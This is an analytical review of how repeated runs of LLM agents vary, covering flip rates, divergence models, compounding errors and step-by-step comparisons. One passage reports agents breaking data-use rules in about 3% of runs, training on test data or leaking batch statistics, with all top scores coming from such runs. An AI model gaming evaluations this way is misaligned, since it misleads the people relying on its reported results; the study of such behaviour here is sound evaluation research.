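Pass/fail results cannot show how much the quality of the work varies. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by repeating one machine learning task many times. The agent receives a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and the agent may run up to 40 experiments to improve the program. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. The original program scores 0.7148.

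Six agents, each pairing one of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with one of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), attempted the task 52 times each. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the best and worst agents' average scores differed by 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was typically 0.0107, so two runs of one agent could easily differ by more than the gap between those averages.

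Three runs per agent were not enough to rank the agents. The average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.006, while the widest gap between two agents using the same model was 0.0053. In comparisons of three-run averages, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

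Scoring added very little noise. Retraining a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002 in the cases checked. The variation came from the programs the agents wrote, although changes on the hosted servers that ran the models may have contributed. Some of the variation was specific to 2006, the year of the test flights. On flights from 2007, the spread between runs was half as large, and the programs kept only a third of their improvement.

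The flip rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so if any improvement counted as a pass, all six agents would look perfectly consistent. But the improvements ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0547. If the pass mark were an agent's own median score, two of its runs would disagree half the time, and whether a run passed would be as unpredictable as a coin flip.

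Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated the experiment with GLM-5.3, a larger relative of GLM-5.3 Flash, in the same three scaffolds. The average score rose by 0.0091, more than seven times its standard error, but if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time. The gain also depended on the scaffold, at 0.0152 in pi and only 0.0055 in OpenCode.

### Whether better models are more consistent

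Rabanser and colleagues looked for a trend in reliability across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each model five times on GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks they had kept from τ-bench, at temperature 0 where possible. Over 24 months of releases, the models' overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

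That score also covers things other than consistency across repeated runs, such as whether an agent handles reworded instructions and whether its stated confidence is accurate. Rabanser and colleagues report that consistency improved little, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. With only 26 airline tasks, modest changes on τ-bench are hard to interpret. If a single task went from five successes to three, the average outcome consistency would fall by almost 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

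Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, so differences in accuracy could also explain why small models did so well. When a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, its lowest possible consistency score falls from 0.36 to 0, so it may become less consistent simply because it no longer fails most tasks. At 80% accuracy, the minimum is 0.36 again.

The results by difficulty fit this explanation. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily as GAIA questions got harder, although Rabanser and colleagues had thought agents might be least consistent on medium-difficulty questions. An agent whose success rate drops from 90% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones is likely to become less consistent, while one whose rate drops from 40% to 10% is likely to become more consistent. Most models' resource use became less predictable on harder questions.

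A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was far more consistent. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. They set the model to low reasoning effort, which limits how much it reasons before acting. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. The flip rate was 1.6%, and allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

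Some of this consistency follows from the high success rate. If each run of a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that two runs disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. This supports the objection that reliability doesn't need separate study because models will become consistent if they come to succeed nearly every time.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep creating harder ones. In the meantime, an agent that always fails the same tasks is safer to use than an equally accurate one that fails different tasks each time, because its developers can find those tasks and guard against the failures.

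The table compares each agent's flip rate with the highest rate possible at its accuracy.

| Agent | Tasks | pass@1 | Flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 50 from OSWorld | 87.2% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5.1 in Explyt's scaffold | 32 from AgentLens | 72.5% | 25.6% | 39.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 500 from SWE-Bench-Verified | 63.5% | 12.1% | 46.4% |
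| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 500 from SWE-Bench-Verified | 34.4% | 22.5% | 45.1% |

GLM-5.1 succeeded more often than Devstral-2 but flipped about twice as often, so a higher success rate did not guarantee more consistent results. The two models were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent than its 87.2% success rate alone would suggest. It completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, but would have completed only about 25 if it had an 87.2% chance of success on every task. Nearly all of its failures were on the same six tasks. Rabanser and colleagues are right that accuracy and consistency do not always rise together, but Astra's results are evidence against the idea that capable models must vary a lot because they know many ways to solve a task.

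Astra's approach varied between runs, with little effect on the outcome. When the task was to tidy up movie titles in a spreadsheet, all five runs succeeded, but the agent needed between two and seven batches of actions, where a batch is a set of mouse and keyboard actions sent together. In the slowest run, which took 97 seconds, it entered a separate formula for each row. In the fastest, which took 40 seconds, it selected all the rows and entered one formula for all of them.

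Astra was somewhat less consistent when Aggarwal and colleagues sped up the connection between the agent and the computer. The agent then sometimes received a screenshot before the program had responded to its last action. In five runs, Astra completed 40 tasks every time, four tasks four times, one task once and five tasks never. The flip rate rose from 1.6% to 4%. Astra also succeeded at least once on one of the six tasks it had always failed before, so an agent that fails a task five times may still be able to do it.

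Failures in the same run may not be independent. At the normal speed, two tasks each failed once in five runs, and the run scores show that both failures occurred in the first run. Two independent failures would fall in the same run one time in five, so this could be a coincidence. But if a temporary problem with a server or the test computers can cause several tasks to fail together, a benchmark score will vary more than the flip rate suggests.

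The OSWorld tasks were also short. Astra took an average of about six batches, or 19 actions, and about 90 seconds per task. On OSWorld2, which has longer tasks, the same model at the same effort took 43 batches and 15 minutes per task, and its average score, including partial credit, was 68.2%. The five-run experiment covered only OSWorld. Astra might also fail the same tasks every time on OSWorld2, but with a success rate in that range, a flip rate above 40% is possible.

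### Long tasks and rare behaviour

Researchers have repeated very long tasks much less often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether agents could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a later checkpoint of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

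Ten attempts can show that the attack is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of the success probability. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, there would have been a 37% chance of one version having at least three more than the other. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these results are weak evidence of it. Distinguishing between true success rates of 30% and 60% would take about 40 attempts with each version, using the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection as before.

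The uncertainty matters less than it first appears for judging how dangerous the model is, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%. With an 11% chance per attempt, near the bottom of the interval, it is still 69%. These figures assume that failed attempts do not make later ones harder, but a real network might block an attacker after the first failure.

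A small number of runs can also miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in 6% of its runs, the chance that ten runs contain no example of it is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. It takes 49 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten runs without a problem do not show that the problem is rare, because a behaviour that occurs in 26% of runs would still be absent from ten runs 5% of the time.

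Because they ran each agent many times, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the finished program broke the rules on data use in 10 of their 312 runs (3.2%). Five programs trained on a file of flights that the agent was only allowed to use for testing. The other five calculated statistics from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict, so the prediction for one flight depended on the others. At that overall rate, a three-run test would miss the behaviour 91% of the time and a ten-run test 72% of the time.

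The violation rate seemed to differ between agents, from 0 of 52 runs to 5 of 52. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash broke the rules most often, but a set of ten of its runs would still contain no violations 36% of the time. An agent with no violations in 52 runs could have a true violation rate of up to about 5.6%.

The seven highest-scoring of the 312 runs all broke the rules. The best of them scored 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that followed the rules. A team that ran an agent several times and kept the highest-scoring program would therefore be especially likely to pick one that broke the rules, unless it also checked the code.

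## Why agreement between runs should fall with each step

Repeated benchmark runs show how often results differ at the end of a task. A simple probability model shows how quickly two runs should come apart along the way. Suppose two runs have taken the same actions so far, and they take the same next action with probability *q*. If *q* stays the same at every step, the chance that the runs share their first *n* actions is

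*q*ⁿ

If *q* is 0.9, two runs share their first 10 actions 35% of the time and their first 50 actions 0.5% of the time. On average, they share *q*/(1 − *q*) = 9 actions before the first difference. Once two histories differ, they can never match again, so agreement never rises. It falls at every step except those where the next action is certain.

Tasks differ in *q*, which slows the average decline. If *q* is 0.99 on half of the tasks and 0.81 on the other half, it averages 0.9, but 30% of pairs still match after 50 steps. Almost all of those pairs come from the tasks where *q* is 0.99. Pass^k exceeds the *k*th power of pass@1 for the same reason.

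### Entropy and the rate of decay

The value of *q* depends on how the agent spreads its choices. If it takes action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two independent runs both take that action with probability *p*ᵢ². Adding this up over all possible actions gives

*q* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

An agent that chooses evenly between two actions has a *q* of 0.5, and one that chooses evenly among ten has a *q* of 0.1, so 1/*q* is the effective number of options. If an agent chooses one action 95% of the time and a single alternative the other 5%, *q* is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which is about 1.105 options. The effective numbers multiply from step to step, so after 50 such steps, two runs are as likely to match as if each had picked evenly from about 147 paths.

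Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a choice is, and it comes in several versions. The version that fits here, collision entropy, is the logarithm of the effective number of options:

*H*₂ = −ln *q*, so *q*ⁿ = exp(−*nH*₂)

Agreement therefore decays at a rate equal to the entropy of each step, *H*₂. With the 95% favourite, *H*₂ is 0.10, so agreement halves about every seven steps. The better-known Shannon entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, gives more weight to rare actions and is never smaller than *H*₂. For the same choice, it is 0.20. Using Shannon entropy as the decay rate would give 0.005% agreement after 50 steps, instead of the correct 0.7%.

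### How well a perfect observer could predict a run

Two runs can disagree often even when each is fairly predictable. If the most likely action at each step has a 95% probability, an observer who knows every probability and predicts the most likely path in advance gets all 50 actions right 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% of the time. Two runs match on all 50 actions only 0.905⁵⁰ = 0.7% of the time. They match less often because they usually differ if either run departs from the most likely path, while the observer is wrong only if the one run being predicted does.

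In general, the chance that two runs match lies between the observer's success rate and the square of that rate. A researcher who can't see the probabilities can therefore still learn from comparing runs. If runs match 0.7% of the time, no forecaster, however well informed, would name the whole path correctly more than 8.2% of the time.

The observer can also make a new forecast as the run goes on. In this model, the forecast's accuracy depends only on how many steps ahead the observer predicts. Whether the agent has taken 5 steps or 500, the observer has a 95% chance of predicting the next action and a 60% chance of predicting all of the next ten.

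### Choices that do not matter and paths that merge

All of these figures depend on what counts as the same action. If half of an agent's runs look up "Alice" and half look up "alice", *q* is 0.5 when the text must match exactly, but can be 1 when only the results must match.

Runs can also take different actions and later reach the same situation. Suppose that two runs in the same situation separate with probability 0.1 at each step, and that two runs in different situations meet again with probability 0.3. Over a long task, the chance that they are in the same situation levels off at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, while the chance that they have followed the same path throughout keeps falling towards zero.

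Two runs of a language model agent that have diverged never quite merge again, because the context keeps a record of everything the agent did. Even if both runs have made the same changes to the same files, their contexts contain different steps, and those differences can affect later choices.

Two runs can take different paths and still often reach the same outcome. For example, an agent might have to read six files, in any order, and then make one edit. It picks the order at random and makes the correct edit 98% of the time, whatever the order. There are 720 possible orders, so two runs read the files in the same order only 0.14% of the time. But both runs succeed or both fail in 0.98² + 0.02² = 96% of cases.

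Runs can also start with the same actions and end with different results. If another agent always reads the six files in alphabetical order and is then equally likely to make a correct edit or a wrong one, any two of its runs share their first six actions but have the same result only half the time.

### A few decisive choices

The second agent's result depends entirely on one choice. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such choices at the level of single tokens. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question once, taking the most probable token each time. Then, at each position, they substituted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and let the model finish the answer 30 times from there. If a substituted token led to a very different mix of final answers, they counted it as a forking token. The Django case would have needed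 this kind of test to show whether token 94 mattered.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara as the answer. In other cases, the most common answer changed at a token that seemed harmless, such as an opening bracket in a maths problem.

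The frequency of these abrupt changes varied by task. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one in 63% of questions that asked the model to join the last letters of four names, 43% of general knowledge questions, and none of the questions about whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips. They also estimated the chance that a sampled answer would avoid every alternative token that sharply changed the mix of results. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. The formula printed in the paper would make it rise as the answer gets longer, but the paper's curves fall, so they probably used the standard formula in the calculation.

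With 30 samples, the estimate of a true share of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so small jumps in such curves may be noise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Forking Fast* using two models with 8 billion parameters each. They took 200 samples per position on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two of them. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as they would if sampling alone caused them. With enough samples, the curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps. So most tokens have little effect on the answer, and some of the apparent sensitivity to individual words comes from having too few samples.

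Neither study tested agents. In the 2026 experiments, answers were at most 1,536 tokens long, and the model had no tools whose results might have revealed a mistake. Extending the method to agents would take a lot of compute. The 2026 study used 1.77 billion tokens on short questions, and Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs averaged about 426,000 tokens each. Bigelow and colleagues reduced the compute needed by about a factor of four, without losing accuracy around forks, by pooling samples from neighbouring positions.

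If agents do have forks of this kind, we can calculate how much of the variance in outcome a fork explains. Let *s* be the chance of success once the first *n* steps are known. The total variance of the outcome is the variance of *s* across paths, which those steps explain, plus the average of *s*(1 − *s*), which they leave unexplained. Suppose a choice sends half of all runs down a path with a 90% chance of success and half down a path with a 10% chance. The total variance is 0.25, and the choice explains 0.16 of it, or 64%. A choice between two wordings explains none of the variance if both lead to a 50% chance of success, even if the text that follows is very different.

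### When outcomes vary most

The simplest model of outcomes supposes that a task has *T* steps, that each step fails independently with probability ε, and that any failure is final. The chance of success is then

(1 − ε)ᵀ

The table uses an ε of 1% and a *q* of 0.9.

| Steps | Success | Flip rate | Same path in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 17% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 39% | 4% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% | 0.07% |
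| 100 | 37% | 46% | 0.003% |
| 200 | 13% | 23% | less than 0.001% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.3% | less than 0.001% |

The variance of the outcome is largest when the chance of success is 50%. Setting (1 − ε)ᵀ to 0.5 gives *T* = ln 2/−ln(1 − ε), or about 0.69/ε. Beyond that length, the outcomes of runs become more alike because a growing share of them fail, while their paths continue to diverge. At 500 steps, more than 99% of runs fail, but an observer has almost no chance of predicting the path a run will take.

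Forecasts also improve during a run. At the start of the 69-step task, success is 50% likely. After 35 steps without a failure, it is 71% likely, and after 60, 91%.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, use the same model but put the peak in variance at 1/ε, or 100 steps in this example. They give the variance as proportional to ε*T*(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹, which is the probability that exactly one of the *T* steps fails. This expression peaks at about 1/ε, and the true variance never exceeds it but peaks earlier. At 100 steps the expression equals 0.37, although a pass/fail outcome can't have a variance above 0.25. The true variance there is 0.23 and already falling.

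Khanal and colleagues also expect the variance to be higher in practice, because a confused agent tends to stay confused and make several errors in a row. Clustered errors can't raise the variance above its maximum of 0.25, but they can change how long it stays near that maximum. Suppose half of all runs never fail and the other half fail with probability 2ε at each step. The success rate then falls towards 50%, so the variance rises towards 0.25 and never comes down. Results on very long tasks could therefore remain unpredictable, even though the independent-error model implies that almost every run will fail.

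The argument about variance between runs also doesn't apply directly to the Variance Amplification Factor, the measure it is meant to support. This factor is the variance of pass@1 across long tasks divided by its variance across short ones. It depends on how much pass@1 differs between tasks, so an agent could have a high factor even if it got the same result every time it repeated a task.

### Uneven error rates

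The formula (1 − ε)ᵀ is also the basis of a well-known argument against language models. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is fully correct only 37% of the time, and longer texts soon have almost no chance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which attributes the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replies that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the chance of a correct text becomes

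(1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e*_key is the error rate for key tokens and *e*_non is the much lower rate for the rest. A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), puts the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%.

If every token has a 1% error rate, a text of 1,000 tokens is entirely correct 0.004% of the time. If only 5% of the tokens (the key tokens) have that error rate and the others fail once in 100,000, the text is entirely correct 60% of the time. But if the share of key tokens stays at 5%, a text of 10,000 tokens is entirely correct only 0.6% of the time. Success still falls exponentially with length, just more slowly. To avoid exponential decline, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text, which *The Architecture of Errors* includes in its model.

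### Compounding errors and recovery

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions. One error can lead to others, though the program can sometimes recover. Because it learns only from situations the expert encountered, a mistake can take it into a situation it hasn't learned to handle, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

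*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. If the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step's loss is between 0 and 1, then the program's expected total loss over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. The bound grows with the square of *T* because an early mistake can spoil all the steps after it. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the program spoils at most 10 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

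This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues give an example, taken from earlier work by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. With the same numbers, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes. The number of mistakes can't exceed the number of steps, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes, so the limit of *T*²ε is uninformative once *T* reaches 1/ε.

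The growth is much slower if recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most *uT*ε if two conditions hold. The program must have the error rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, and a single mistake must cost at most *u* if the expert then takes over. If the expert could always recover within five steps, *u* would be about 5, and the limit in the example would fall from 10 to 0.5. To meet the first condition, they propose letting the program act, asking the expert what the program should have done in each situation, and adding the answers to the training data.

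*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, lists text generation among the uses of imitation learning. The comparison with agents is natural because a model that learned from human text has to continue from its own text when it works on a task. But the theorems limit only the average performance lost to mistakes. They don't limit how much that loss varies between runs, or show that any particular agent's errors compound. An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and fixes its code meets the condition for errors to grow slowly at that step, while one that sends an email to the wrong person may not be able to recover.

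### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a language model's accuracy stays constant over a long task. They began with the independent-error model, which gives the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* when each step has accuracy *a*:

*H* = ln *s*/ln *a*

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A small gain in accuracy can therefore let the model complete much longer tasks. This calculation assumes that accuracy is constant, that steps are independent and that the model doesn't correct its own errors, but experiments in the same study show that accuracy is not constant.

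Each model received a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn it was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven smaller models in this test, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

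To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the length of the context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. But accuracy fell further as the researchers added mistakes to the history, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning.

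Self-conditioning can begin only after a run's first mistake, so it cannot explain why so few runs were free of errors. Qwen3-32B's early failures must have come from its error rate when the history was still correct. Self-conditioning does affect what happens after the first mistake, which matters for partial credit and for tasks that allow recovery. It should also make runs less alike, because an early mistake makes more mistakes likely, while a run that happens to start well is likely to stay accurate.

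The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that each answer depended less on previous ones because the earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. In a separate test, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the constant-accuracy formula, that is about one error per 10,000 steps.

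The addition task has only one correct path, and its strict scoring leaves no way to undo a mistake. Agents with real tools often have several correct paths, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. However, they also found self-conditioning on three more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA.

### Recursive Semantic Divergence

In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a score that estimates how much two runs would disagree if both continued from the current turn. They also use the score as a training signal.

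The score adapts bisimulation, a way of comparing states by the futures they lead to. Two states are bisimilar if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. A bisimulation distance turns this into a number by adding the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between the states that come next. Abichandani and colleagues replace the difference in reward with a difference in meaning between two actions. It is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. For two runs that start from the same conversation *s*, with *d*ₜ as the difference between their actions *t* turns later, Recursive Semantic Divergence is

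*U*(*s*) = average of (*d*₀ + γ*d*₁ + γ²*d*₂ + …)

Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure can be above zero for a state compared with itself, because the agent may act differently each time it continues from there. With γ set to 0.8, a disagreement ten turns ahead counts for 11% as much as one now, and the next five turns carry two-thirds of the total weight. On a task with hundreds of steps, the score therefore mainly predicts disagreement in the near future.

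Computing the average directly would take many runs from every turn. Abichandani and colleagues instead collected repeated runs, had GPT-4.1 label the differences between them, and trained a small neural network to estimate the score from the text of the conversation. The trained network estimates the score at each turn without further runs.

Two actions with different meanings differ by at least 0.5, so *q* is at least 1 − 2*U*, where *U* is the score. A score of 0.1 therefore means that two runs take equivalent next actions at least 80% of the time. The score also depends on how long disagreements last. With a *q* of 0.9, it would be 0.5 if each disagreement affected only one turn, but 1.79 if runs that separated contradicted each other at every later turn.

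These figures describe the exact score, and the guarantee for the network's estimate is weak. Abichandani and colleagues prove that errors in labelling and in summarising the conversation shift the score by at most five times their combined worst-case size. GPT-4.1 labelled 2.3% of identical tool calls as contradictions, so the worst labelling error is 1. The guarantee therefore allows the estimate to be off by 5, the score's entire range.

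A more basic difficulty is that runs can separate and later reach the same state. The method pairs actions by turn number and doesn't realign runs after they separate. In an example from the paper, one run books a hotel and then a flight, while the other books the flight first, and both end with the same confirmation. The first two pairs of actions count as contradictions, so the disagreement is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8 out of a possible 2.44. A bisimulation distance based on rewards would be zero if both orders earned the same reward and led to the same state. Because the method compares actions, its disagreement score can be high even when the agent's result is almost certain.

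## Experiments that compare runs step by step

If two runs of an agent that have matched so far take the same next action with a fixed probability, the share of pairs that still match falls exponentially with the number of steps. Several studies have compared repeated runs in enough detail to test this on real agents. The runs usually diverged almost immediately, but most were too short to show much about what happens later.

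### The first different token

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of coding runs and recorded the first token at which they differed. At the recommended temperatures in nano-agent, the median was token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B, counting from the end of the shared instructions. They report that the first difference always fell within the first 1% of the trajectory, with a median of 0.5% for DeepSWE-preview. These percentages probably include the shared instructions, because otherwise token 5 would be 0.5% of a run of only 1,000 tokens, which is too short for agents that made about 31 tool calls per run.

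These positions show little about behaviour, because a changed word need not change an action. One run may write "Let me look for the class" and another "I'll look for the class" before both issue the same search command. If half of all pairs differ by token 5, two runs agree on each token about 87% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one pair in a million would match for the first 100 tokens, so an agent that reasons for 100 tokens before its first command would almost never repeat its reasoning word for word, even if it issued the same command every time.

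The same agents' runs differed much less in outcome than in text. The estimated flip rates were only about 5% for Qwen3-32B and 10% for DeepSWE-preview, partly because both agents failed most tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that longer trajectories amplify variance, but they leave tests on longer tasks to future work. Their measurement stops at the first token that differs between two runs, so it can't show whether the runs diverge further after that.

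### The first different action

Mehta compared actions across the ten runs of each of the 200 HotpotQA questions. The agent could search for titles by keyword, retrieve the text under a title, or finish with an answer. At temperature 0.7, the four models averaged 4.2 to 5.4 steps per run. The ten runs of each question produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

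The four models answered the same questions with the same three tools, but their rates of early divergence differed widely. Llama's ten runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The figure for all four models together was 18.8%, which implies about 15% for Gemini.

In Yagubyan's office tasks, 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, but this doesn't show that divergence is concentrated at the start, because the tasks were very short. Easy tasks took an average of 1.9 tool calls and hard ones 3.0. If first divergences were spread evenly over three calls, 67% would fall in the first two.

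Yagubyan also claims that a monitor checking only the first two calls would capture 60% of all behavioural variance. However, the 60% figure counts where differences begin and does not measure their size. Two runs might first differ in how they capitalise a name, then call entirely different tools from step 3 onwards. The count would record an early divergence even though almost all of the variation came later.

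*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, September 2026) gives better evidence of early separation, because its agents had up to eight turns. It used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up patient records and writes orders such as referrals and medication requests. The researchers chose 50 tasks that can involve writing to the record and ran each task five times with each of two small models at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total.

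In the table, a task counts as different if at least one of its five runs differed from the others. The orders column covers only tasks where the agent placed an order in at least one run.

| Model | Temperature | Paths differed | Differed on the first turn | Orders differed | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 28 of 50 | 12 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 49 of 50 | 40 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 50 |
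| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 35 of 50 | 27 | 11 of 21 | 11 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 50 of 50 | 50 | 43 of 43 | 21 of 50 |

Altogether, the runs took different paths in 162 of the 200 cases. In 129 of those (80%) they separated on the first turn, and in the rest they separated by the fifth. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the divergence as immediate rather than cumulative.

These rates grow with the number of reruns, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report how often the orders in two runs of the same task differed. They differed in 8%, 29%, 33% and 78% of pairs, listed in the same sequence as the table. The researchers did not test whether the two models differ and caution against comparing them. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so a leading model might be much more consistent.

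### Tools, arguments and order

The first divergence doesn't show how much of the rest of the run differs. Yagubyan therefore scored tools and arguments separately over whole runs. The tool score applies the edit-distance measure used for action-order consistency to tool names, and it averaged 0.87. The argument score is the share of argument values that two runs have in common at the same step, and it averaged 0.69. Agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but often with different arguments.

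Some of the gap between the scores comes from how they treat an extra call. The argument score pairs calls by position and is zero for any pair of calls that use different tools. If one run makes an extra call at the start, every later call shifts by one position and may score zero, even if the arguments are the same. The edit distance counts the extra call as a single insertion.

Agents were less consistent on the four tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The argument score was 0.52 on these tasks, compared with 0.72 on the others, and the tool score was 0.79, compared with 0.89. A vague request has several reasonable interpretations, so some of the variation may be between equally good answers.

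Yagubyan concludes that clarifying the task does more for consistency than changing the model. The paper compares a standardised difference of 0.74 for ambiguity with a share of variance of 0.08 for the choice of model, but these are on different scales. With 4 vague tasks out of 19, a standardised difference of 0.74 also corresponds to a share of about 0.08. Ambiguity and the choice of model therefore explain about the same amount of the variation in arguments, although the effect of ambiguity is statistically clearer because it rests on a single comparison. Llama 3.3 70B also stood out in its choice of tools, scoring 0.71 while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

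Rabanser and colleagues found that the kinds of action agents took varied much less from run to run than the order in which they took them. They call this pattern "what but not when" and suggest that it reflects a limit in how agents plan. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, where they have a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where they can search the open web.

Under these formulas, however, the frequency score can never be lower than the order score. Each change needed to make two sequences match shifts the shares of the actions by at most a limited amount, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence shrinks small differences in shares further. Suppose one run reads five files and then makes five edits, while another reads eight files and then makes two edits. Both read before they edit and differ only in how often they do each, yet the order score is 0.70 and the frequency score is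 0.93. A gap between the two scores would therefore appear even if agents varied only in which actions they took and how often, and not in the order. To show that the order itself varies, a study could compare runs that took the same actions the same number of times.

### From different actions to different results

In the clinical study, runs of the same task differed more often in their paths than in their results. With Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, the paths differed on 49 of the 50 tasks, the orders on half of the tasks where the agent placed any, and the verdict on 12 of the 50. For example, two runs can look up the same patient with different requests and still write the same referral.

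When the orders differed, they often differed substantially. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that on 26 of the 43 tasks with orders, the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28 tasks, runs that placed orders disagreed on clinical content such as a code, a measured value or a dose. In one case, the agent recorded the same blood pressure as "118/77" under the systolic code, as 118 under the diastolic code, and as 77 under the diastolic code.

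On 12 of the 43 tasks, runs sent their orders to different addresses on the record server. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by sending an identical order to both kinds of address. The server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench reports success to the agent for any order it can parse, without passing the order on to the server. An agent that used the wrong address therefore got no error message that might have led it to try again.

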